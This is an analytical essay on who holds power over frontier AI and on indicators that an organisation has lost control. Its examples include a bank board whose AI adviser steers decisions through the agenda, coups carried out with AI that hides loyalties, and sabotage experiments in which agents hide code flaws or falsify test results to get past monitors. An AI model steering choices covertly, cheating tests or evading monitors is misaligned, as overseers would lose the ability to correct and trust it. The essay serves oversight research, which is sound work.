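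Four questions are a fairly good test of whether a person or organisation holds power or only a title. Can they start or stop a system? Can they set the options that others choose from? Can they withhold something others need? How easily could others replace them?

The laboratory that supplies the bank's AI model has power over the bank because it can shut off the model, its updates change which loans the agents recommend, and the bank cannot lend without the model. But if the bank kept another company's model on standby, it could replace the laboratory within a day, and the laboratory would lose most of this power. A laboratory's power also depends on who its customer is. A laboratory that could ruin a regional bank can still lose a dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic did in 2026.

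### Laboratory executives

The best argument that laboratory executives hold power is that there are so few of them. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reports in *2026* (2026) that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on connecting AI models to their own software, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Economists measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results, which here gives about 4,070. The American merger guidelines of 2023 treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The executives of these three companies decide what their models refuse to do, when new versions replace old ones and who may use the strongest models.

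One objection is that customers can switch suppliers. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports on a January survey of 100 large companies by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. OpenAI received about 56% of the companies' spending on models, but 81% of them used three or more families of models. Each investor's figures give its own company a share of about 55%, which is a reason for some caution, although the surveys were ten months apart and covered different customers. Customers can also switch to freely downloadable models. Menlo Ventures estimates that these account for 4% of spending but 19% of usage, which implies that a unit of use costs less than a fifth as much on them as on other models.

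Market leaders can also lose their position quickly. Anthropic passed OpenAI in April among business customers of the payments company Ramp, with 34.4% paying Anthropic and 32.3% paying OpenAI. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*, had never seen a software industry where newcomers could "disrupt market leaders in a matter of months". By October Anthropic was at 44.8%, OpenAI at 40.6% and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI at 6.3%, up from 4.1% a month earlier. Kharazian (2026) adds in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that average prices fell 21% in a month, and that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. Most of that 1% are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services firms, so a slump among them could hurt both AI companies at once.

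Because customers can switch, no single laboratory has secure power over them. Switching does much less to limit the power of the laboratories as a group, because a bank that leaves Anthropic for OpenAI still depends on a laboratory for its judgement. In the same way, the bank could always have dismissed any one of its 120 loan officers, but it could not have made loans if all of them had left.

Executives could also lose their jobs to AI. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to replace office staff from the bottom of a company up, until only the top executives remain. They say replacement would naturally stop there if the top executives were making the decision. A board might then notice that AI runs the company better than its chief executive does, though they call this their most speculative step.

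### Seizing power without many helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people might use AI to take power illegally. Plotters have always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse, as a KGB unit did in Moscow in 1991. If AI could do their work, a head of state, a general or the head of a laboratory would need far fewer willing people. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI systems might obey one leader instead of the law, that someone might hide loyalties in a model others trust, and that a few people might keep the strongest AI for themselves.

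A group that succeeded in a coup would pass all four tests at once, which nobody in 2026 does. It would need AI good enough to run much of an army or a civil service, and its opponents would have to lack anything comparable. Armies still depend on people, and several leading laboratories have similarly capable AI. The plotters would also have to trust their AI completely, because they would have removed the people who could have restrained it. A coup is therefore more plausible if one laboratory pulls far ahead, or if a government automates its forces before deciding who may command them.

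Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse such work and to let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to share access to the strongest systems. Training models to refuse raises the question of who may decide what they refuse, which Anthropic and the Pentagon spent most of 2026 disputing in court.

### Governments and security agencies

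The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that the government had historically kept this label for foreign adversaries. The designation required military contractors to cut their ties with Anthropic and threatened a contract worth up to $200 million.

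Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion by two to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that the law it was applying depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and it feared that people could die if the model refused during an operation. The court found that fear reasonable, according to a summary by the law firm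 Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

The Pentagon could stop using Claude and make its contractors stop too, but Anthropic never gave it the unrestricted model it had asked for. Losing the Pentagon's business did not ruin Anthropic either, since the share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic rose by ten percentage points between April and October.

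Governments have stronger tools than a refusal to buy. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. Tech Policy Press, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, says they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. Laboratories have no comparable legal power over governments, and this ability to compel is the strongest argument that governments will eventually hold power. But a subpoena only obtains documents or testimony, and a lawsuit may take years to produce damages or a court order, so neither would stop a training run at short notice.

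The main objection is that governments need the companies they are trying to control. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that some governments depend on AI companies for investment and taxes as well as for their own operations. In October, 17 former senior security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider its Anthropic ruling. Their filing cited the Pentagon's continuing interest in Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If only three companies sell a model good enough for a task, a government can blacklist one and still choose between the other two, but if it blacklists a second, the remaining company can largely set its own terms.

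The case also complicates safeguards against coups, because a model that refuses to help with an illegal seizure of power has a built-in restriction, and the appeals court accepted built-in restrictions as grounds for excluding a supplier. The former officials warned that no company could promise safe products if the Pentagon could blacklist companies over any safeguard it disliked. The Pentagon also has a point, because a company that decides which lawful operations an army may carry out has a power that voters did not give it. Congress could take that decision away from both the Pentagon and the company by writing the limits into law.

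### Rulers who no longer need workers

Citizens might lose power over their governments even as those governments gain power over AI companies. Drago and Laine describe a version of this that they call the "intelligence curse", in which rulers and companies lose their incentive to invest in people once AI does the work. They think powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people produce taxes or profits and can help remove a government by voting or revolting.

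Suppose a state spends €120,000 on a child's schooling and later collects €300,000 in extra tax because the child grows up to earn more. If AI cut that extra tax to €100,000, a treasury that cared only about revenue would close the school. Drago and Laine use this logic to answer people who say that parents will always want human teachers. That may well be true, but someone would still have to pay the teachers.

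A real treasury answers to politicians, who also care about staying in office. Drago and Laine build on the comparison with oil states, and two countries they discuss suggest that the wish to stay in office matters a great deal. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog, the political scientists who compared the two countries, think such rulers spend on welfare when they see a threat to their rule.

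The strongest objection to the intelligence curse is that rulers won't neglect citizens just because their money no longer comes from workers. Citizens would also have to lose the power to threaten the government. Automated police could remove the threat of revolt, but elections would be harder to remove, at least in countries where governments that lose still leave office. Drago and Laine themselves argue that the outcome is not inevitable. They want to put AI in the hands of ordinary people, develop tools that make workers more useful instead of replacing them, and strengthen democratic institutions.

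### Owners of chips, data centres and capital

Every other candidate needs computing power. Drago and Laine expect landlords and energy companies to earn more than ever in an automated economy, even as café chains lose their customers. Owners of scarce equipment do best on the third test, because they can withhold something that nobody else can quickly supply. For example, only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines used to print the most advanced chips.

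Investors can also withhold money. Menlo Ventures calculates that AI brought in $1.70 of revenue this year for each dollar spent on developing models. Frontier laboratories receive 69% of that revenue, or about $1.17, and must still pay to run the models. If these figures are right, a laboratory that wants to grow quickly will probably need outside money for some time.

However, owners do not fully control how others use what they own. An empty data centre earns nothing, so an owner who cut off a large laboratory would have to find another tenant of the same size. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that investors cannot take back the part they have already built. Owners also need a state to enforce their contracts, and the state can limit whom they sell to. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019. Capital therefore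 gives its owners considerable power over laboratories but little protection from governments.

### AI systems themselves

AI systems could gain power because people let them run things. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that AI agents already make innumerable decisions that no person reviews and pursue tasks as they understand them, so the law will need ways to influence them directly. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and defend itself in court, and it would confirm each action with a digital certificate traceable to the owner. A lawsuit could then take away the money and computing power that the AI managers need for their goals.

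This proposal aims at accountability, but it would separate title from power about as completely as a company can. The owner would hold the title while the AI managers set the options and made the decisions. Whether the owner kept any power would depend mostly on the fourth test, which is whether the owner could replace the managers with equally good ones.

AI systems currently do badly on two of the tests. They depend on computing power that somebody else owns, and laboratories replace them every few months. It is also unclear which AI would hold the power, because agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. A thousand copies of Claude might share one aim, or they might work on separate tasks and never act together.

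Algorithmic corporations might weaken this objection. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to share control only with systems that have the same goals, since they could lose their resources if they chose wrongly. Corporations that chose badly would run out of money. The survivors would have stable aims and their own computing power, which would make the law's task easier but also make them much stronger candidates for holding power.

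### How an adviser takes over a board

An AI system can gain power without owning anything. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the American research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to study how this happens. They identify three routes: fewer people take part in decisions, AI systems gain a share in making them, or AI systems influence which options people see. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) quotes Boudreaux calling the last route, agenda control, "the most subtle".

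The model is built on decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a choice if their members agree. Such a coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux measure how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

Suppose the regional bank's board has five human members and decides by majority. Any three can settle a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The board has money for one new lending programme. Two members rank farms first, then builders, then shops. Two others rank builders first, then shops, then farms. The fifth ranks shops first, then farms, then builders.

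Now the board, short of time, lets an AI adviser bring it two options instead of three. If the adviser leaves out shops, farms beat builders by three votes to two. If it leaves out farms, builders beat shops by four to one, and if it leaves out builders, shops beat farms by three to two. The adviser can therefore decide which option wins by choosing which one to leave out, even though it casts no vote and every member votes honestly.

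Later a member retires, and the board gives the empty seat to the adviser. The table shows the number of minimal coalitions that can get a proposal adopted, assuming members cannot add their own.

| The adviser's role | Minimal coalitions | People in each | Can people decide without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives advice only | 10 groups of three | 3 | Yes |
| Controls the agenda | 10 groups of four | 3 | No |
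| Controls the agenda and has one of five votes | 6 groups of three | 2 | No |
| Decides alone | 1 group of one | 0 | No |

The coalitions grow before they shrink, so their size alone would be a misleading measure. Their composition is more informative, because the adviser belongs to every coalition from the second row onwards. The adviser's control of the agenda also matters more than its vote. If the adviser kept its seat but the board took back the agenda, any three of the four remaining people could still decide without it.

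Moon and Boudreaux define the end state as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice, as in the last row. This definition also needs a check on who is in the coalition, because a board of five people who decide everything unanimously has only one minimal coalition too, even though no AI has taken any power from them.

They suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as military operations. Requiring three people would exclude the third row but allow the second, where the adviser already controls what the board can choose. The bank could do better by letting any member put a proposal on the agenda, but this would help only if the members knew what the adviser had left out. They might not know that after ten years without loan officers.

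The example also exaggerates the adviser's power, because few boards have preferences that form such a neat cycle. If four of the five members put farms first, the adviser could still keep farms off the agenda, but it could not make farms lose a vote.

### No one

Power could also belong to nobody, as in the race between the laboratories or in Critch's production web. One way to test this is to imagine replacing a participant with someone who has different aims. If a more cautious chief executive took over a laboratory and investors soon forced a return to the old pace, the chief executive had little real power. Rosenbacke and colleagues add the case of agents that keep following an instruction after the person who gave it has moved on, as the bank's agents might with its old 2% limit.

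The strongest objection to the claim that "no one" would hold power is that a few companies can coordinate more easily than a crowd. Thousands of wheat farmers cannot easily agree to grow less, but three companies take 95% of business spending on connected models, and their leaders could negotiate directly. Antitrust law or Chinese rivals may still prevent an agreement, but the companies would have some power even under those constraints.

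Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue that one party can act without waiting for the others. They examined fifty older ways of holding people to account, from football referees to banking supervision, and found that almost all began when one party adopted a single rule. This is encouraging, but it probably overstates how often the approach works, because a list of surviving institutions leaves out the rules that one party tried and then dropped when nobody else adopted them.

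In 2026, arguably no one sets the pace of frontier AI or directs its development as a whole, but some firms and governments can block specific things others want to do. Anthropic refused the Pentagon two uses of Claude, the Pentagon shut Anthropic out of defence work, and a Dutch export rule keeps China from buying the best chipmaking machines.

### Who gains and who loses

The individuals likely to benefit are those who already own shares or land, or hold a senior position, when AI replaces most workers. Drago and Laine imagine a future in which people explain someone's influence by saying that an uncle once worked at OpenAI. Talented people with no money, who can now rise by being good at a job, would lose out. Drago and Laine also expect rich countries to admit fewer immigrants once they no longer need foreign workers, which would hurt families and countries that rely partly on money sent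 home.

A person can also benefit from AI while losing influence over decisions that affect them. Boudreaux says AI has increased his agency, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to manage. The farmers in the bank's valley might be equally pleased with AI that plans their planting and still have less say than before over who gets a loan.

A country with no frontier laboratory depends on a foreign company and on that company's government. If its tax office runs on an American model, the model's developer could raise the price and the US government could restrict the sale. An export ban could come as abruptly as the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, when Hegseth issued the formal decision only four days after announcing it. That order applied to American agencies and contractors, not to foreign governments.

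Such a country can protect itself partly by waiting. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls after someone has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. If a capability cost $1 billion at first and the cost halved every year, a government willing to spend $125 million could have it after three years. The power that comes from withholding AI therefore fades, although the leading countries may have more advanced AI by then. A government can also download an open model, which nobody can take back, but it still needs chips to run it.

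Countries without AI laboratories differ in bargaining power. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the European Union can set conditions for selling to some 450 million people. A small, poor country that only buys AI has none of this leverage. If AI replaces the call centre and office work it sells abroad, it will lose income just as it needs more money to pay its AI suppliers.

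Which countries hold power may depend on more than chips and models. In RAND's *Expert Insights* (2026), the political scientist Michael Mazarr suggests that the countries that do best may be those that cope best with AI's social shocks. A country with no AI laboratory but a trusted tax office and good retraining for workers might then gain ground on a richer rival that has laboratories but constant unrest. The idea is plausible, but no country has yet been through a shock large enough to test it.

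## Signs that an organisation can no longer steer

A regional bank's board could keep meeting, voting and signing contracts long after an AI adviser had taken over its agenda, and the minutes would look the same as before. To find out whether the board still had effective authority, someone would have to measure what happens when a person disagrees with the AI or when the AI stops working.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That is the right goal, but harm is a late warning sign for a bank whose bad loans take two years to default. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control.

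A good indicator has to detect when an organisation has lost effective authority, do so early enough for it to correct its course, and be hard to manipulate. Many obvious candidates fail at least one of these tests. In lending, for example, the number of loans with a human signature measures only formal authority, the default rate rises too late, and loan officers can easily exaggerate the hours they spend on review.

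The longer a repair would take, the earlier the warning must come. Suppose the bank wants to be able to rebuild to its former 120 loan officers within two years. Each officer can train three newcomers in that time, so the bank needs at least 30 officers to start with. If it loses a fifth of its officers each year and replaces none, it will reach 30 after a little over six years. A board that takes six months to respond should therefore set the alarm at 34. If it waited for defaults to rise, it would lose another 36% of its officers in those two years.

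### Why heavy use of AI is not enough

Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, but that figure alone doesn't show that Anthropic has lost control. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* explains why such a share is less impressive than it sounds. AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code with little effort, and staff may use it as much as possible just to learn how.

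Even an accurate measure of AI's share of the work would show only who does the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) compares automation with higher-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software than they could in machine code. The software still does roughly what they intend.

An organisation can rely heavily on AI and still be in control. Two banks could each let AI agents decide 95% of loan applications, but if one has staff who can take over within a week and the other has nobody, only the second has lost control of its lending. A third bank might use AI only to choose which proposals reach the board, and be worse off than either. Heavy use makes a failure more damaging, so it is a good reason to check the other indicators.

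### A name, a date, a number and a tested stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Which person inside the organisation can stop a system, and who is answerable if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsider checks that decision, and what power does the outsider have after disagreeing?
3. What happens once AI is building AI faster than people can check the results?

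An organisation's answer is valid only if it names a person with the authority to decide, gives the date the arrangement took effect, includes a number that someone else could measure, and describes a stop procedure that the organisation has used or has tested in front of an independent observer. An organisation that has never stopped or tested anything can still give a valid answer by saying so.

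The bank would fail the first question if it replied that its credit committee "oversees all AI lending". It could pass by saying that Ana Ruiz, the head of credit, has been able to halt the agents since 1 March, that people challenged 400 decisions and the bank changed 60, and that an auditor watched Ruiz switch the agents off on 9 October. This answer is better because outsiders could find out if it was false. A journalist could discover that Ruiz had left in June, or a customer could ask the auditor what happened on 9 October.

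The bank could adapt the third question to its supplier by saying how long it tests each model update and what it does if the next update arrives before testing is finished.

Even if an organisation can name the person responsible, that person may not dare to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend the protection that Toyota gives its workers, any of whom can pull a cord to stop the production line without being punished. They also ask who can dismiss outside supervisors and who pays their pensions. The same check would identify a head of credit whose bonus depends on lending more.

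A shutdown test can also be misleading. If Ruiz turned the agents off for ten minutes on a Sunday, that would prove only that the switch works. The bank can survive two days without its agents even if it is unprepared, so only a test longer than that would show whether it could cope with a real stop. Frequent use of small powers is also weak evidence that anyone will use a large one. The Swiss financial regulator had raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest ones before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

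Three of the four people who wrote the proposal disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, and they accept that no theory shows their measures will work. The proposal is still worth trying because answering its questions takes little effort and reveals nothing about how capable a laboratory's models are. A tested ability to stop a system would also be useful evidence for regulators. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires people to be able to override and stop a high-risk system, not just to be present.

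### Two clocks, and the debt they can miss

For laboratories, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing two numbers for each new generation of model. The first is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose contents it set in advance. They call this the time to check rather than the time to understand, because a team can finish a list of checks without fully understanding the model.

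If the time needed to train a model keeps falling while the time needed to review it stays the same, reviewers are coming under pressure. But a good review can take longer than training without the laboratory losing control. A laboratory that built a model in two months and checked it in three could still be careful, provided it waited for the review before taking the next step.

Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore put more weight on review debt, meaning unresolved findings about one AI system that a laboratory carries into the building or release of the next:

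new debt = old debt + new findings − findings resolved

Suppose each review takes two months and produces 40 important findings, such as a test on which the model may have cheated, and staff can resolve ten a month. A laboratory that builds a model every six months can resolve all 40 before the next one is ready. If it builds one every three months, staff resolve only 30 in that time, and the backlog grows by ten with each model. After four models, the laboratory has 40 unresolved findings, a full review's worth. Comparing review time with building time would not reveal this backlog, because a review still takes a month less than building a model.

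Review debt is a better indicator because it measures whether people finished the work that a decision depends on, but it is easy to manipulate. A laboratory could look less hard for problems or record serious ones as minor. Rosenbacke and colleagues reasonably allow a laboratory to accept an uncertainty explicitly instead of resolving it, but a laboratory in a hurry could accept its whole backlog this way. Laboratories should therefore report accepted findings separately, with the name of whoever accepted them.

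One proposal is for each laboratory to publish in advance what it must complete before its next major step, much as medical researchers register what will count as success before a trial begins. An outside supervisor would time the building and review work and keep the raw records, because a laboratory could start timing the building late or narrow the review to make it easy to finish. Until such a supervisor exists, the laboratory would do this itself and publish the definitions it used.

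### The oversight gap

Review debt covers findings already made. Chan and colleagues address the wider problem of work that nobody checks properly. They define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets, and distinguish it from oversight capacity, the ability to provide oversight.

Suppose a laboratory's work needs 1,000 hours of careful review a week. Its staff have time for 800 but spend 300 of those on new experiments, leaving a gap of 500 hours. Hiring more reviewers could close 200 hours of the gap, but the other 300 result from managers' choice to put staff on experiments instead of review. Hours are only a rough measure, since an engineer who knows the code can check far more in an hour than one who has never worked on it.

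More automation could widen the gap or narrow it. AI agents produce more work to check, and their mistakes may be harder to spot. But they also leave detailed logs, and a laboratory can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics in four groups. Five of the metrics are experimental. In one experiment, a laboratory tells an agent to sabotage research in a realistic test environment and counts how often its monitoring detects the sabotage. The monitoring might catch 40 of 50 attempts, or 80%, but the breakdown may matter more than the total. If it caught 29 of 30 attempts to hide flaws in code but only 11 of 20 attempts to falsify test results, the laboratory would have good reason to distrust its test results. The experiment cannot show how often an agent would try sabotage without being told to.

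After each major decision, a laboratory could survey staff on whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted with little change. If AI had proposed the options for 4 of 20 training runs last year and 15 of 20 this year, it would have gained a large influence over the agenda even though people approved all 20. Staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

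The three operational metrics track research as it happens. One compares defect rates in AI-written work at different levels of human review. If 6% of unreviewed code changes turn out to be faulty, compared with 2% of reviewed ones, review seems to be helping. If the rate for reviewed changes rises to 5% while the rate for unreviewed ones stays at 6%, reviewers may have stopped reading carefully. The comparison is fair only if the laboratory chooses at random which changes to review, because otherwise people will send the riskiest ones to the reviewers.

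The other four are organisational and include a list of what agents may do without approval. If agents could start experiments costing up to $1,000 in January and up to $100,000 in June, people have given up much of their authority, even if nothing has gone wrong. But the written list may differ from practice, because managers grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics show automation only after it has happened. The clearest examples are faults found after release and real attempts at sabotage, which appear once something has gone wrong. The share of research spending that goes to computing power also rises late, and it can rise for unrelated reasons, such as higher chip prices. The sabotage experiment and the permission list give earlier warnings.

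Headcount can be a late or early warning sign, depending on its purpose. A laboratory that has already cut its researchers learns little about automation from counting them. The bank can get an early warning from the same kind of count if it sets the alarm at 34 officers rather than 12.

Even good metrics could barely move just before a large change. If people made only the final choice of research direction and AI did everything else, handing that choice to AI would barely raise the average level of automation, but it could remove the last human limit on the pace of research.

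### A scorecard for the bank

The bank needs something simpler than 14 metrics. The values below are illustrative, and a real bank would have to set its own.

| Measure | A bank in control | A bank that is not |
|---|---|---|
| Response lag for a planted fault | 10 days | 7 weeks |
| Decisions changed after a challenge | 60 of 400 | 2 of 400 |
| Time lending can continue without AI | 60 days, with 5 days needed to replace it | 2 days, with 2 years needed |
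| Agents with no known owner | 2 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Staff who can assess loans unaided | 120, all tested this year | 12, none tested |

An auditor could measure the response lag by adding 20 fictitious farm applications to the system, arranging for the agents to misread the applicants' tax records, and timing how long the bank takes to notice and correct the fault. The bank would learn its lag before a real farmer lost a loan. Managers should not know the date of the test, or they will assign their best people to watch the system that week.

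A challenge could be an appeal from a farmer or an objection from an officer. The bank can learn little from the share of decisions it changes until it knows how often its agents are wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) therefore recommends comparing how often people override a machine with its measured error rate. The bank could estimate that rate from the random sample of applications that its officers decide unaided. If the agents are wrong 2% of the time, 1,000 decisions should contain about 20 errors. Officers who override only one of those decisions have caught at most a twentieth of the errors. If they override 100, at least 80 of the overridden decisions were probably right.

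Planted faults can also flatter the reviewers, because the agents' own mistakes may be harder to see. Ghanem measures this with a ratio, which for the bank would be

*ρ* = share of the agents' own errors that officers miss / share of planted errors that they miss

If officers miss 20% of planted errors but 60% of the agents' own, *ρ* is 3. If the agents get 2% of the bank's 60,000 decisions a year wrong, the bank would estimate from the planted test that 240 are still wrong after review, when the true number would be 720.

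The difference arises partly because officers who read the agents' verdict first no longer judge independently. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. When they used AI, excessive trust in it accounted for 45.5% of their errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers form a view before seeing the machine's, and give a reason whether they agree or disagree. It also suggests checking a sample of agreements for signs that reviewers approved the machine's view without scrutiny.

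The third measure is a numerical version of the switch-off test, so the bank should confirm it by switching the agents off. To check the fifth, an outsider could ask staff to assess, without AI, old applications whose outcomes the bank already knows.

### Agents that nobody owns

An agent can keep running after its owner changes jobs, so Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a register that gives each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. The agent stops on that date unless someone renews it. The bank would have to compare the register with its computer logs to find unregistered agents. It should also count the agents per owner, because a manager could otherwise bring the number of unowned agents to zero by naming one colleague as the owner of all 200.

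Unknown AI agents seem to be common in organisations, but the best-known figure is rough. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals. In the previous year, 82% had discovered agents they did not know about, and only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Yet 68% were highly confident that they could see all their agents. If the percentages cover the same respondents, at least half were highly confident despite having discovered unknown agents within the year.

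Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. The headline also goes further than the answers support. A company that has discovered an agent now knows about it, and if an agent surprised the security team, the department that built it may still have approved it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprises Are in Time to Trust Phase* (2026), a second survey, found that 84% of respondents doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access, but another vendor commissioned it. The surveys support the conclusion that many firms have agents they cannot account for, but not that 82% do.

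A high count of stray agents can be a good sign, because a bank that searches its systems every week will find more of them than one that never looks. The scorecard should therefore record the date of the last search.

### False alarms and misses

A safe firm may record few stops. Suppose one bank has one serious fault in a year and stops it, while another has ten and stops only one. Both would report one stop, even though the second bank missed nine faults. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore do not use the number of stops as a score. They prefer to count decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to stop the system.

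That count can also mislead. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight, and that people may not appeal because they do not know how or fear the consequences. A farmer who will need another loan next spring may well keep quiet. If the bank changes only 2 of 400 decisions, its agents may be excellent or its appeals process may be useless, and somebody has to read a sample of the cases to find out.

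A total absence of dissent is suspicious. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a Talmudic rule that an accused person went free if every judge voted to convict, because if no judge could find anything to say for the accused, the court had stopped looking.

A team that finishes a review in two days may have been careless, or it may have had a small update, good tools and years of experience. A long review can still miss a serious fault. Review time is worth recording, but planting errors for reviewers to find is a much better test of whether they are paying attention.

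The bank also has to decide how many bad values should trigger an investigation. One should be enough, even though this will cause more false alarms. If each of the five measures wrongly flagged one healthy bank in ten, and did so independently, 41% of healthy banks would get at least one warning. Requiring two warnings would cut this to 8%, but a bank that could not lend for a week without its agents would be in serious trouble even if its other four values were perfect. For the same reason, the bank should not average the five measures into a single grade.

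Some losses would not show up on the scorecard. A bank could do well on every measure while slowly dropping the customers its agents serve badly, or keeping a 2% loss limit that it no longer knows how to change. The measures cover the ability to set and revise goals less well than the other three conditions of control. The bank could add a drill in which the board raises the limit to 4% in a copy of the system and staff time how long the agents take to follow the new limit. It should also keep a dated record of its goals.

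People will manipulate any of these numbers once their pay depends on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. The bank's officers could adjust loans by €1 to raise the share of decisions they change. An outsider who reads a random sample of cases would notice, which is a good reason to have a few cases read closely alongside the numbers.

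### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish several indicators, mostly of how much work AI does. Anthropic has reported staff estimates of their own productivity and the share of its code written by Claude, and OpenAI has compared its agents' working time with that of its researchers. These indicators cover part of what Chan and colleagues ask for. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic report, refers to research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such staff surveys.

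Figures on how often people have to step in, which OpenAI also publishes, are a better measure of control. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, and that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Claude has clearly improved, but the success rate could also rise if staff became less careful, because another copy of Claude judges these sessions and counts one as a success only if the work needed no corrections. The bank's agents seem more accurate for the same reason when officers stop checking their work.

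A less obvious sign is that staff ask their colleagues for help less often. OpenAI reports that several teams held office hours for researchers with failing experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The simplest explanation is that agents now solve these problems faster, which is good for research. It could also mean that fewer people are learning how the systems work. An Anthropic employee said of days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is only an anecdote, but a laboratory could test whether staff still understand its systems by asking them to repair a planted fault without AI.

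Companies sometimes publish numbers that make them look worse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". The risk report containing that estimate also disclosed that the bioweapon filters had been off for contractor chats for eleven months. A daily count of unfiltered conversations would have revealed the problem on the first day.

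Anthropic's risk report came out on 14 August and covered events up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers a month's delay long at the current pace of AI development. He adds that a trust that could request an outside review of the report had not done so.

Both companies have also stopped work in practice. OpenAI had its two-week pause, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and kept some closed until people could review them by hand. These pauses are better evidence of control than a written policy, although each company was stopping its own work after a problem had been discovered. In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had described who outside the company could order a stop.

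Neither company appears to publish the two clocks or its review debt. Review debt would probably be easier to start with, because a laboratory that reviews its models should already have a list of findings. It would only have to report how many serious ones were still open when it began training the next model.

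## Signs that a society can no longer steer

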